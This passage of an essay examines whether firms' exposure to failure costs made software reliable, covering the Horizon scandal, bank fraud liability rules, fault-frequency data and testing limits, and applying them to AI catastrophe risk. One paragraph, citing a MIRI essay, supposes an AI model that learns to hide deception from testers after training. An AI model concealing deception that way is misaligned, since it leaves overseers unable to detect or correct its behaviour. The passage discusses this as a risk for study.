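Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the UK Post Office, is a much worse case. Sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, used it to record their takings. Its errors made money appear to be missing, and around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted, according to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*. Some went to prison or lost everything they had, and some took their own lives.

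Freeths' *Governance Lessons From The Post Office Horizon Failure* (2026), a law firm's account written after the public inquiry's hearings, dates the first errors to 1996. The Post Office put speed ahead of further testing, and by 1999 branches across the country were using the system. When the system showed a shortfall, the Post Office made the sub-postmaster repay the money. According to Freeths, the Post Office gained millions of pounds this way and noted the profit without asking why the numbers did not add up. While this lasted, the Post Office's private loss from these errors was negative, whereas the definition of s assumes that a failure costs the firm something.

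The cost came much later and fell mostly on others. By 30 September 2026 the redress schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. That averages about £120,000 each. The state owns the Post Office, so most of this is taxpayers' money. Fujitsu has been slow to contribute. Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* reported in June 2026 that a parliamentary committee had urged the company to make an interim payment "immediately". At the start of December, a headline in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News* still described Fujitsu's contribution as yet to come.

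Horizon is also still in use after the scandal. In June 2026 the Post Office delayed signing a contract to replace it, the third such delay, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026). The government has ordered an investigation of the software that branches used before Horizon. One of those programs, Capture, was probably faulty too, according to a 2024 report by the advisory firm Kroll that Lloyd cites.

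These cases are famous because they went badly, so they can't show whether firms with a high s fail less often. They are better evidence of how quickly firms correct an error. Knight's losses forced it to stop within the hour. CrowdStrike bore only part of the damage, but its customers could see who was responsible and could leave. Within five days, 97% of the affected computers were believed to be working again. Wrongful prosecutions based on Horizon continued until 2015. Sub-postmasters could not choose another accounting system while they ran a branch, and when they reported an error, the Post Office could treat them as thieves.

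### Other reasons why software became reliable

Better and cheaper tools could have made software more reliable even if firms' losses had not changed. In the exponential model, a tool that doubles k, the effectiveness of spending, reduces the remaining risk exactly as much as doubling the firm's share of the loss would. A long decline in failures is therefore not enough to tell which of the two happened.

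Spending on prevention provides a partial test. In the same model, once a firm spends more than 1/k on prevention ($10 million in the earlier example), better tools lead it to spend less. Developers seem to have spent more. NIST reproduces estimates that integration and system testing grew from about 10% of development effort in the 1960s and 1970s to 30% in the 1990s. This suggests that failures were becoming more expensive for developers or their customers, as we would expect if premise 1 were true. But programs were also becoming more complex, which would increase spending by itself because it raises the starting risk. The estimates also come from an unpublished master's thesis, so they are weak evidence.

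A firm's losses from outages may explain why it adopted ideas that made software more reliable, but not why those ideas existed. Much of the knowledge came from people who had no outages to pay for. Hoare traces the best practice of 1996 to academic research that was more than twenty years old. His example is structured programming, which avoids jumps from one part of a program to another. IBM adopted it after a mathematical theorem convinced senior managers that programmers could always do without jumps. The computer scientist Regehr (2012) would rank modularity first among the ideas that made software reliable. If engineers divide a large program into well-separated parts, each developer can mostly ignore the size of the whole.

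Regehr also said he had no idea whether software was better or worse in 2012 than in 1996. He knew only that most people could use a computer all day without much trouble, even though some critical systems had grown at least a hundredfold. Without a good measure of reliability over time, nobody can say precisely how much improvement there is for firms' own losses to explain.

A post on the Surfing Complexity blog that borrows Hoare's title, *How did software get so reliable without proof?*, objects that Hoare overlooks the people who operate software systems. It argues that the larger systems of software and people became so reliable, not the software by itself. This matters for premise 1 because the operators often work for the customer. After the CrowdStrike outage, for example, Delta's staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. Part of what looks like reliable software is therefore work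 that customers pay for, and the developer's own losses did not produce it.

Sales lost to competitors are part of a firm's private loss, so customers' ability to switch is not really a rival explanation. It does change what premise 1 means, because the pressure to make software reliable then depends on competition as well as on the cost of an outage. Google's managers ask how reliable competing services are, whereas the Post Office had no need to.

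Aircraft software is the clearest exception to premise 1. An airliner may not carry passengers until its maker has satisfied a regulator that the software is safe. The usual standard, DO-178C, sorts software into five levels according to how much harm a failure could do, and requires the most thorough checking where a failure could cause a crash. Even if the maker would bear little of the loss, it can't choose a lower level for that reason. Google also notes that in safety-critical systems the acceptable risk is usually part of the product's definition. Such care is expensive, and Hoare mentions reports that comprehensive testing of critical space software costs about four times as much as less rigorous testing.

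Certification weakens the most striking evidence in Hoare's puzzle, which is the low count of deaths from the failures people feared most. Those failures were in medical equipment, aircraft and nuclear power stations. Regulators supervise all of these fields, so the count is weak evidence of what firms would do if only their own losses mattered. Private losses may still matter in aviation, since a crash is also a disaster for the maker and the airline.

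### How much of premise 1 survives

The evidence does not show that firms made software reliable largely because they bore the cost of failures. Users bore most of the cost of errors in NIST's estimate, academic researchers supplied many of the methods, and the law often required precautions where software could kill people. The evidence much better supports the narrower claim that a firm, with the tools available to it, makes a service about as reliable as its own interests require, mainly its interests in keeping customers and avoiding repair work. Google's targets are good evidence for this, and Horizon shows how long errors can last when a firm has neither of these reasons to fix them.

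The narrower claim can support optimism as well as pessimism about AI. An optimist could argue that a low share may be less dangerous than premise 2 suggests, because software became good enough for most purposes even though developers bore perhaps a third of the cost of its errors. But a third is far above the share that premise 3 assumes for a catastrophe. Users also kept developers' errors tolerable by testing, finding workarounds and restarting machines, which they could do because they survived the failures and had time to respond.

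## Payment fraud and the question of who pays for it

Knight Capital, CrowdStrike and the Post Office differed in so many ways that comparing them cannot show how much each one's share of the losses mattered. Payment fraud offers a better test. In the 1980s and early 1990s, American and British banks ran similar cash machines under different rules about who lost the money when a customer denied making a withdrawal. Regulators and card networks have since moved fraud losses from one party to another on known dates, so the same industry can be compared before and after. Fraud is a failure of security rather than reliability, unlike most outages, but some disputed withdrawals were computer errors.

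### Cash machines in America and Britain

Dorothy Judd, an American Citibank customer, denied making several cash-machine withdrawals charged to her account. Citibank insisted that she must have made them. The judge ruled that the bank could not simply claim that its systems were infallible, because that would place an impossible burden of proof on the customer. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson explains in *Liability and Computer Security* that American banks then had to refund a disputed withdrawal within 30 days unless they could prove that the customer was attempting fraud.

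When customers complained of fraud, British banks told them that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) describes one such customer, a woman in Hastings whose bank harassed her when she complained. A clerk at the bank had issued an extra card for her account and made 43 withdrawals of £200, a total of £8,600. The bank discovered the thief only because he confessed.

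Anderson gives two reasons to think that this policy encouraged fraud. Staff could steal more safely when they knew that nobody would investigate a complaint. Banks also kept no central record of complaints, so they could not see patterns of fraud, and they misread the evidence they did notice. Thefts by staff usually occurred at machines near the victim's home, but English banks took a disputed withdrawal close to home as a sign that the customer had been careless.

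The banks' estimates of their own errors were also unreliable. In June 1992 the minister responsible for bank regulation claimed that errors affected at most two cash-machine transactions a day out of three million. Pressure from a lawsuit raised the figure to 1 in 250,000, then 1 in 100,000, then 1 in 34,000. Anderson guessed 1 in 10,000. With about a billion transactions a year, the minister's figure implies roughly 700 errors a year and Anderson's 100,000.

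British bankers expected the American rule to bring an avalanche of false claims. According to Anderson, such claims cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year. In higher-risk areas such as New York and Los Angeles, banks put cameras in cash machines to settle disputes.

### Did British banks lose more?

Later accounts also say that Britain had more fraud. *Information Security Economics* (Anderson and Moore) states that British banks "spent more on security and suffered more fraud". *Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Schneier, 2005) also names the Netherlands as a country where poor regulation let banks pass the cost of fraud to customers. *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs* (Moore) reports that British banks had higher fraud losses per head, and cites Anderson's 1993 paper. But that paper gives no national totals, so the best-known claim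 about the case has no published figure to support it. *Proper incentives for proper IT security management* (Gonzalez and Trček) simulates the two systems from a few qualitative statements, because it had no data on losses over time.

Bank records could not easily have settled the question anyway. When a British bank rejected a complaint, the customer bore the loss and the bank recorded no fraud. An American bank that refunded a false claim would have recorded a fraud that never happened. Totals from these records would therefore have made Britain look safer than it was.

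Other differences between countries also matter. In 1993 Italy had the worst card forgery, with losses of almost 0.5% of the money passing through its cash machines. Anderson attributes this to fake cash machines and to real ones that were not connected to the bank's central computer, so criminals could copy one card dozens of times and use the copies simultaneously. This explanation does not depend on who paid for the fraud. Anderson collected much of his evidence as an expert for customers who were suing the banks. *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (Anderson, 2015), the slides from a later talk, reports that the case involved 2,000 people, 13 banks and £2 million in refunds. He was open about this role, but lawsuits bring out the banks' worst failures, and American banks did not face similar scrutiny from a lawsuit.

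The evidence on spending is better, and it seems to contradict premise 2. Anderson found that British banks used *hardware security modules*, tamper-resistant computers that keep customers' PINs secret from the bank's own programmers, while most American banks protected PINs with ordinary software. By late 1990, only about 300 of at least 1,000 American processing centres had installed the modules. Anderson had expected American banks to spend more on security because they bore the losses. In *Security Economics*, he recalls being puzzled until the economist Hal Varian suggested that British banks had grown careless because the rules shielded them from the losses, an effect known as moral hazard.

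Carelessness explains why fraud might be higher in Britain, but not why British banks bought more equipment. According to Anderson, they bought it to win disputes. A bank with a security module could tell a court that no employee could have known the customer's PIN. In the earlier spending formula, this lowers the bank's share of the loss, s, rather than the chance of failure, so the money appears in the accounts as security spending but protects no one else.

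Cheap procedures could matter more than equipment. One bank required two members of staff to handle unissued cards and PINs together. A manager abolished the rule to cut costs, but the bank didn't reduce its staff, and losses from theft rose tenfold. Managers in the affected departments kept quiet about the losses to protect their careers. Losses therefore change a bank's behaviour only if someone inside is willing to report them.

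The comparison is good evidence that British banks neglected complaints because they could, but weak evidence that total fraud was higher in Britain, and it doesn't measure how much the rule mattered. Gonzalez and Trček report that European banks later changed the rule and took on the burden of proof themselves, after fraud damaged their reputations.

### Chip cards and the liability shift of 2015

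The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds the same data every time, so a criminal who copies it can make a working counterfeit. A chip produces a new code for each payment, which a copied stripe cannot do. But a chip card gives no extra protection in a shop that can read only stripes, and a chip reader doesn't stop copies of cards that never had a chip. Banks therefore had a reason to wait for shops to install chip readers before issuing chip cards, and shops had a reason to wait for the cards before installing the readers.

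In October 2015 the main American card networks changed their rules to break this deadlock. Until then, the bank that issued a card had generally paid when a criminal used a counterfeit of it in a shop. Under the new rules, the shop's bank paid if the genuine card had a chip but the shop could not read chips, and it normally passed the cost on to the shop. The issuing bank still paid if the genuine card had no chip, or if both sides had adopted chips.

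Suppose a chip reader costs $500 and would prevent $2,000 of counterfeit fraud. Under the old rules, a shop that bought one would have saved its customers' banks $2,000, whereas under the new rules it saves that money itself. A café that expects only $100 of such fraud still has no reason to buy the reader, and the purchase would also be a net loss for the café and the banks combined. The networks did not have to order anyone to adopt chips or work out what each shop should spend.

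The effect of the liability shift is hard to separate from the effect of chip cards. Chips prevent fraud with copied magnetic stripes no matter who pays for it, so a fall in counterfeiting mainly shows that chips work. The liability shift contributed only to the extent that it led firms to buy cards and readers they would otherwise have bought later or not at all.

A chip also doesn't stop a criminal from typing a stolen card number into a website. Britain had introduced chip cards with PINs about a decade earlier, and Moore and Anderson report that fraud in shops fell while remote card fraud and fraud at foreign cash machines rose steeply. Criminals had found they could copy British cards and use them abroad. The banks had correctly expected losses from lost and stolen cards to fall within Britain, but remote fraud cost them much more than they had expected. Many then decided to give customers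 devices that checked the PIN for online payments. Figures for counterfeit fraud alone therefore exaggerate how much such a reform achieves.

### Compulsory refunds in Britain

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a criminal persuades someone to send money, perhaps by pretending to be from their bank or the tax office. Because the victim authorises the payment, banks had no general duty to refund it. British consumers lost £460 million this way in 2023. Many large banks had signed a voluntary refund code. That year, its members refunded 68% of their customers' losses, while other firms, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee, refunded 17%.

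On 7 October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) made refunds compulsory for most such payments between British accounts. The firm that sent the money must normally refund the victim within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and the firm that received it pays half of the refund. The sending firm may deduct up to £100, and it may refuse a customer who did not take enough care, unless the customer was vulnerable. The rule doesn't cover international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or most transfers between a customer's own accounts.

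The rule changed some firms' incentives much more than others'. Firms that received stolen money had generally paid nothing towards refunds, and now they paid half. Firms outside the voluntary code also faced a much larger bill for scams on their own customers. Members of the code already refunded most of those losses, and their share of the bill for outgoing payments may have fallen because the receiving firm now paid half.

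*Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned from Frontier Economics, found that in the rule's first year the monthly value of APP scams was on average 21% lower than between April and December 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 40,000 to 35,000 a month.

Firms mostly changed their behaviour where their incentives had changed. Members of the code described refinements to controls they already had, while firms outside it more often reported new investment. At one firm outside the code, the prospect of refunds led the chief executive to order a review. The firm then introduced machine-learning models, closer monitoring of incoming money and a way to hold suspicious payments, and its losses were about half what it had forecast. Members of the code also said that the rule had strengthened the case for controls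 on incoming money, for which they had previously paid little.

This still does not prove that the rule caused the whole fall. It applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected group for comparison. Fraud fell most at firms where it had been highest, as it would if the rule worked, but unusually high rates also tend to fall on their own. Much of the evidence on motives consists of firms' own accounts of their decisions, given to the regulator's evaluator. Britain also extended a service that checks whether the name on an account matches the name the payer typed, although the largest banks had used it since 2020.

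Refunds, unlike fraud, have clearly increased. Frontier Economics estimates that firms refunded 65% of all APP losses in the year after the rule began, up from 54%. The PSR (2026) gives a higher figure of 88%, or £316 million, for the 18 months to March 2026. It leaves out losses the rule does not cover, such as international payments, which explains much of the gap. Customers reported 438,300 claims in that period, and almost a third fell outside the rule.

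The quarterly totals leave some doubt about whether the fall in fraud has lasted. Firms refunded £173 million in the first year, according to The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year*, and £249.6 million in the 12 months to March 2026, according to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026). Together with the £316 million total, these figures imply refunds of about £66 million in the first six months, £107 million in the next six and £143 million in the six after that. Some of this rise was inevitable because the PSR counts only scams that took place after the rule began, and counts them when the firm closes the claim, which for an investment scam may be more than a year later. But fraud may also have grown again after September 2025, when Frontier Economics' data end.

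The banking trade body UK Finance also counts claims when firms close them. It reported £461 million of losses in 2025 through Faster Payments, the main British system for instant transfers, about the same as in 2023. Frontier Economics, which found a 21% fall, attributes the difference to old investment scams that victims reported late. When it excludes investment scams and counts by date of claim, its data agree with UK Finance's. Its finding therefore applies to scams that victims discover within about six months, and the effect on scams discovered later is unknown.

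### How much of the fraud moved elsewhere

Criminals who find one kind of payment harder to exploit can switch to another. International APP scams, which the refund rule does not cover, grew by about £39 million a year. If the rule caused all of that growth, more than half of the £73 million fall was fraud that moved to international payments, and total fraud fell by only £34 million. Frontier Economics does not know how much of the growth the rule caused, and it could not measure any shift into cryptocurrency.

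Displacement nearly cancels the estimated benefit. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, handling claims and administration, which reduces the £73 million benefit to between £17 million and £29 million. Assuming that slow scams fell in the same proportion as quick ones adds £18 million, but counting all the growth in international scams against the rule subtracts £39 million, leaving a result between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics thinks the true figure is probably positive, because fraud would otherwise have grown as more payments moved online and criminals began to use AI.

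The PSR found no evidence that refunds had made customers significantly less careful, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026). One reason may be that only 24% of consumers knew about the rule, so customers could become less careful as more of them learn of it.

### Whom to make liable

In a paper written in Anderson's memory, Moore asks when the law should move cybercrime losses from individual victims to banks, payment firms and online platforms. He uses his own loss as an example. In April 2024 he paid a fraudulent PayPal request for $789.99 after wrongly concluding from a text message that his wife had approved it. When he reported it the next evening, PayPal closed the case within 20 minutes because he had authorised the payment. It didn't suggest that he contact his bank. The payment didn't clear until more than a day later, so Moore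 thinks a quick warning would probably have stopped it.

He then grouped the losses that victims reported to the FBI by whether intermediaries such as banks usually pay for that type of crime.

| Who usually pays | Reports in 2023 | Losses in 2021 | Losses in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediaries | 382,897 | $0.9 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Victims | 299,996 | $6.7 billion | $11.5 billion |

Moore concludes that intermediaries keep losses down when they have to cover them, and that criminals have moved to crimes for which intermediaries do not have to pay. Even excluding investment fraud and business email compromise, in which criminals trick firms into paying false invoices, the crimes for which victims pay cost about $4 billion in 2023, more than six times the total for those for which intermediaries pay.

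The table probably exaggerates the effect of liability, though. Someone whose bank has refunded a stolen card payment has little reason to tell the FBI, unlike someone who has lost their savings. An investment scam can also persuade a victim to hand over a lifetime's savings, which a thief with a copied card would find hard to take whoever bore the loss. The British refund rule is better evidence because it changed who paid for the same crime. The fall after it was about a fifth, much smaller than the 18-fold difference between Moore's two groups.

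To decide who should bear a loss, Moore uses a test from accident law. Courts and legislators should assign liability to the *least-cost avoider*, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply, even if someone else is more to blame. For false invoices, he thinks this is usually the bank. A business may never have seen the trick before, while its bank has watched criminals try it on other customers for years and can spot unusual payments. Moore also asks how closely a company's service is involved in the crime and whether the company can know what is happening. PayPal easily meets both criteria because it hosted the fraudster's account and delivered the request. A money-transfer firm such as Western Union typically doesn't know what a payment is for, so Moore doubts it could do much. Ransomware victims usually pay in Bitcoin with no bank in between, but criminals often hold accounts at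 cryptocurrency exchanges, which regulators could pressure.

By the same test, the British rule may charge too few companies. Many APP scams begin on social media or by telephone, and a bank that can interrupt a payment still can't remove the advertisement that persuaded its customer to make it. Some of the people Frontier Economics consulted objected that the rule does not give online platforms and telephone companies the same incentive as banks.

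### When moving a loss changes behaviour

The evidence from fraud supports a limited form of premise 2. Firms usually work harder to prevent avoidable losses when they have to pay for them. But several features of payment fraud make prevention easy.

The losses are frequent enough that a large bank can soon see whether a change to its warnings helps. British customers reported an average of about 24,000 APP claims a month after the refund rule began. Somebody must also count the losses. British banks in the early 1990s could not manage a problem whose size they had guessed wrongly, perhaps by a factor of more than 100.

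Each loss can also be traced to particular firms, because the payment record shows which firm sent the money and which received it. The PSR can therefore split the cost equally between them without deciding which was at fault. When a scam payment goes to a foreign account, the PSR cannot charge the receiving firm, and these payments are one of the areas where fraud grew.

The firms can afford to pay. More than 99% of claims eligible for a refund fall under the £85,000 limit, and Frontier Economics found that most firms could absorb the cost, although it weighed more heavily on some. The firms can also act against the fraud, since they control the accounts the money passes through.

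Finally, the incentive works only if the firm cannot pass the loss back to the victim. British banks did that for years by blaming their customers, and the refund rule still lets a firm refuse to refund a customer who was careless. So far, firms have rejected only 3% of claims on that ground.

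## What frequent small failures teach and rare large ones do not

When British banks had to refund scam payments, they gained a motive to prevent scams. They already had the information to do it, because customers were reporting thousands of scams a month. Software firms usually had both the motive and the information, because outages cost them money and showed their engineers where the faults were. An AI developer could have a motive to prevent a catastrophe but lack the information, because catastrophes are rare.

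If the law made a developer bear the whole cost of a catastrophe, and the developer could pay, its share of the loss, s, would be 1 and its financial motive to prevent one would be as strong as possible. But because no such catastrophe has ever happened, the developer would have to guess how likely one is and which precautions prevent it. It would learn little from ten years without one. The chance of such a decade is 99% if the annual risk is 0.1%, but still 35% if the annual risk is 10%. A bank that changes a warning and sees its monthly fraud reports fall from 1,000 to 900 has better evidence after one month that the change helped.

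Not knowing which precautions work can do as much harm as underestimating the risk or bearing only a small share of the loss. In the earlier example, the fully liable firm spent $46 million on precautions, which left a risk of 0.1%. If half of that money had gone to measures that did nothing, the remaining risk would have been 1%.

Information without a motive is no better. Sub-postmasters reported Horizon's errors for years, but the Post Office had no financial reason to fix them.

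### Two kinds of mosquito

Hoare compares debugging to fighting mosquitoes by swatting the ones that bite. This fails with real mosquitoes, which go on breeding in the swamp, but works well with software. He suggests that some bugs cause failures immediately, so programmers soon find and remove them, while others cause failures so rarely that people can live comfortably with many more of them. Customers use even general-purpose programs in very repetitive ways, so once programmers have fixed the code that customers usually run, customers rarely run code that hasn't been fixed.

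This was a conjecture, and Hoare asked whether anyone could observe the two kinds in practice. Edward Adams of IBM had published relevant data in 1984. He classified the faults behind failures in nine of the company's most widely used products by how often each would cause a failure. *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) gives the averages.

| Average time between failures from one fault | Share of faults | Share of failures |
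|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The times are in years of use, which add up quickly when many customers run the same product. The 1.4% of faults that caused failures most often accounted for more than half of all failures, while the rarest third accounted for less than 1%. The pattern was almost the same in all nine products. The faults ranged gradually from frequent to rare instead of forming two separate kinds, but the pattern supports Hoare's main point. The true proportion of rare faults was probably even higher, because the data could not include faults that had not yet caused a failure for anyone.

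For ordinary software this is mostly good news. Adams concluded that, once a product had been in use for a long time, a typical user would do better to wait for most of the remaining faults to cause trouble than to install fixes in advance. Hatton (2001), citing Adams in *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure*, reports that about one fix in seven was itself faulty. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, confuses faults with failures when using Adams's data to argue that testing may miss the faults behind a third of failures.

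This advice makes sense if all failures do about the same damage, and so does that of Cobb and Mills, who were promoting their own development method. They recommend testing software the way customers will use it, and calculate from Adams's data that this increases the time between failures 21 times as effectively as trying to test every path through the code. But suppose a fault causes a failure once in 5,000 years and does $10 billion of damage each time. Its expected cost is $2 million a year, while a fault that causes a $10,000 failure every 1.58 years costs about $6,300 a year. Tests based on ordinary use would probably find the $10,000 fault and miss the $10 billion one.

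### How much a long record can prove

A long period of use puts an upper limit on the failure rate from a program's remaining faults. *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, by Bishop and Bloomfield, derives this limit from the number of faults at release and the time the program has been running.

A fault with a failure rate of λ per hour has a probability of e^(−λT) of causing no failure in T hours. If programmers fix every fault the first time it fails, this is also the probability that the fault is still there. Its expected contribution to the failure rate is then

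λ·e^(−λT)

A fault with a high λ contributes little because programmers have probably removed it already, and a fault with a very low λ contributes little because it hardly ever fails. The worst case lies in between. The derivative with respect to λ is (1 − λT)·e^(−λT), which is zero when λ = 1/T, and the contribution is then 1/(eT). So if a program started with N faults, its expected failure rate is at most

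N/(eT)

For a program with 100 faults and a million hours (114 years) of use, the limit is about 3.7 × 10^(−5) failures an hour, or about one every three years. According to Ladkin, the standard for the most critical aircraft software allows at most one dangerous failure in a billion hours. The program would have to run for about 3.7 × 10^10 hours, or 4.2 million years, before the limit fell to that rate.

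The program may be much safer than this limit. Bishop and Bloomfield expect it to be too pessimistic by less than a factor of ten for most realistic software, and their later paper on log-normal failure rates derives a tighter limit. A program whose 100 faults had the same spread of failure rates as those in Adams's data would stay below the first limit. It would fail 0.84 times a year at first. After 50 years of use and perfect repairs, it would fail 0.15 times a year, so customers would see 82% fewer failures, but 87 of the 100 faults would remain.

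Popular software can accumulate experience very quickly. A million copies running continuously would reach 4.2 million years in a little over four years. This helps each user, but it doesn't help if a single failure anywhere would be a catastrophe. After M copies have run for a time t, the limit for each copy is N/(eMt). For all the copies together it is M times as high, which is

N/(et)

Running more copies of a system does not change the upper limit on the yearly chance of a failure across all of them, because more copies find faults sooner but also give each remaining fault more chances to do damage. If a system contained one fault capable of causing a catastrophe, ten years of use would reduce the limit only to 3.7% a year. Reducing it to one in a million a year would take about 370,000 years. These figures also assume that somebody survives the first failure and fixes the fault.

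The formula also assumes that people keep using the software in the same way. A new use may trigger faults that earlier use could not have revealed, and for those faults, time in use has to be counted from when the new use began. Bishop and Bloomfield found signs of this in records from a telephone switching system. Its failures became more frequent even after extensive use, apparently because engineers were installing switches at new sites with different configurations. AI developers regularly replace their models and customers keep finding new uses for them, so a good record with last year's model is only partly relevant to this year's.

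### What testing can establish

A firm could try to find rare faults by testing instead of waiting for them. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, calculates how long this would take for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and a single failure would still be too little evidence for a confident estimate of the failure rate.

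Extrapolating from early progress does not help either. In one experiment, testers removed a series of bugs from a program, and its chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1%. Butler and Finelli calculated that if this trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft target once testers had removed 23 bugs. But finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority result. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in ten billion hours. But if the teams made some of the same mistakes, the true rate might be one in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would think the system more than 300 times safer than it was.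 When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. The same problem could affect an AI developer that relies on several layers of safeguards.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). As Ladkin explains it, tests can make engineers confident that software fails less than once in a million hours only if the engineers were about that confident before testing.

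Software this reliable may exist even though tests of the whole system usually can't prove it. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Testing can also be practical when it runs much faster than real use. Butler and Finelli estimate that a system that handles only one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. AI developers may be able to test this way because they can simulate many situations much faster than they would arise in reality. But somebody must still judge whether the system behaved correctly in each test, and the simulated situations must resemble the dangerous ones.

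### Learning from smaller failures

An optimist can reply that near misses, deliberate tests and small incidents could teach developers how to prevent a catastrophe they have never experienced. Hoare's account of testing supports this. He says good manufacturers treat a failed test as evidence of a problem with their methods, so they look for the cause instead of just repairing the product. If the same bad practice produces many harmless faults and one catastrophic fault, the harmless ones can lead engineers to correct the practice in time.

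Engineers have learned in this way before. According to Hatton, as many as one in four iron railway bridges collapsed in the 1850s, until engineers discovered why. The Tay Bridge in Scotland fell in a gale in 1879, killing 75 people on a train, and the builders of the nearby Forth Bridge then made it far stronger than necessary. Each collapse was a disaster for the people on the bridge, but others could still build the next one better. Self-driving cars are a more recent example. A commenter on the forum post *AI demands unprecedented reliability* points out that some have become about as reliable as human drivers, and that a failure injures or kills a few people, not billions.

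Fixing small failures helps prevent a large one only if they have the same causes. They can in bridges, because bridges of similar design face similar loads. But an AI model that gave a novice good instructions for making a biological weapon would be doing what its user asked. A developer could spend years correcting its model's wrong answers without making that less likely, and might even make the instructions better.

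People must also be able to diagnose a small failure to learn from it. In 1989 a design flaw in engine-control software nearly destroyed a Chinook helicopter. Another Chinook crashed in Scotland in 1994, killing all 29 people on board. Investigators found no evidence that the software had failed, and the official verdict at the time blamed the pilots. Hatton objects that software often leaves no trace when it fails, so the lack of evidence did not rule out a software failure. Even after the crash, nobody could establish whether the 1989 near miss had been a relevant warning.

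A firm may also remove only the failures that people can see. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in December 2025, applies this concern to AI. Its author used to assess risks at ExxonMobil. MIRI campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence development. The essay also supports such a halt, although authors in its series speak for themselves rather than for MIRI.

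The essay distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver soon notices a flat tyre but may not notice a flat spare until it is needed. A refinery safety valve that has jammed open may cause no trouble until a furnace malfunctions and workers need to cut off its fuel. People usually get a chance to fix an evident failure, but a hidden one makes the next emergency worse.

AI developers sometimes test a model by giving it an opportunity to deceive them. The essay warns that training the model to pass such tests may also train it to deceive them more skilfully, but gives no estimate of how often this happens. Suppose a model behaves deceptively in 100 of 1,000 tests and the testers notice 90 of these cases. After training, they notice only nine. The model may now be deceptive in just ten cases, or it may still be deceptive in 100 and hide 91 of them. A developer that loses business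 only over failures that customers notice would save the same amount of money either way.

People can sometimes rule out a catastrophe without any failures to learn from, if they understand the system well enough. During the Manhattan Project, some scientists worried that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. According to the MIRI essay, the physicist Arthur Compton decided to leave the project if the chance was above three in a million, and the scientists knew the relevant physics well enough to calculate it. The essay argues that AI developers have only benchmark tests, without a comparable theory or the decades of records that an oil company uses. Because there are no such records, the essay's own estimate that superintelligence is extremely likely to cause human extinction depends on arguments about how such systems would behave, as does a developer's more optimistic estimate.

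## Software security, where much of the loss falls on others

Customers can tolerate a fault that ordinary use triggers once in 5,000 years, but an attacker who knows about it can trigger it immediately on every machine that has it. Good security therefore requires firms to find rare faults before attackers do. That is expensive, and the firm that wrote the software often bears little of the loss if it doesn't try. Security is a good test of premise 2 because it involves the same industry and tools as the reliability record, but more of the damage falls on others.

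### Why firms protect software too little

A hijacked computer mostly harms strangers, as the routers in the Aisuru botnet did. Moore's *The Economics of Cybersecurity* describes an earlier botnet, Reactor Mailer, which at its peak sent more than 180 billion spam messages a day, 60% of the world's total. At least 220,000 computers took part each day, so each may have sent about 800,000 messages. Their owners had little reason to pay for protection, because the spam went to other people.

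Firms sometimes create this kind of risk to save money. Moore describes electricity companies that connected their control systems to the internet, which lets them manage equipment remotely and hire from a much larger pool of engineers. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory showed the danger by destroying a large diesel generator with remote commands.

One firm's security can also depend on another's, a problem the economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal call interdependent security. Suppose two firms share a network, and each would lose $10 million in a breach. An unprotected firm has a 20% chance of being breached by a direct attack. It also has a 20% chance of catching an infection from its neighbour if the neighbour is unprotected. Protection costs $1.8 million and stops direct attacks but not infections.

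If the neighbour is protected, a firm that buys protection cuts its risk from 20% to zero. This saves $2 million on average, which is more than the $1.8 million price. If the neighbour is unprotected, the same purchase cuts the firm's risk only from 36% to 20%, which saves $1.6 million and isn't worth the price. Both firms may therefore stay unprotected and expect to lose $3.6 million each, although they could both be safe for $1.8 million each. If a firm also had to pay for the infections it passed on, protection would save it $3.2 million, and the firm would buy it whatever its neighbour did.

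Moore credits Varian with the point that firms won't protect themselves if they expect a weaker link elsewhere to leave them exposed anyway. Other firms' precautions can also discourage spending on security, if a firm can rely on them instead of taking its own. Moore attributes this concern about free-riding to Kunreuther and Heal.

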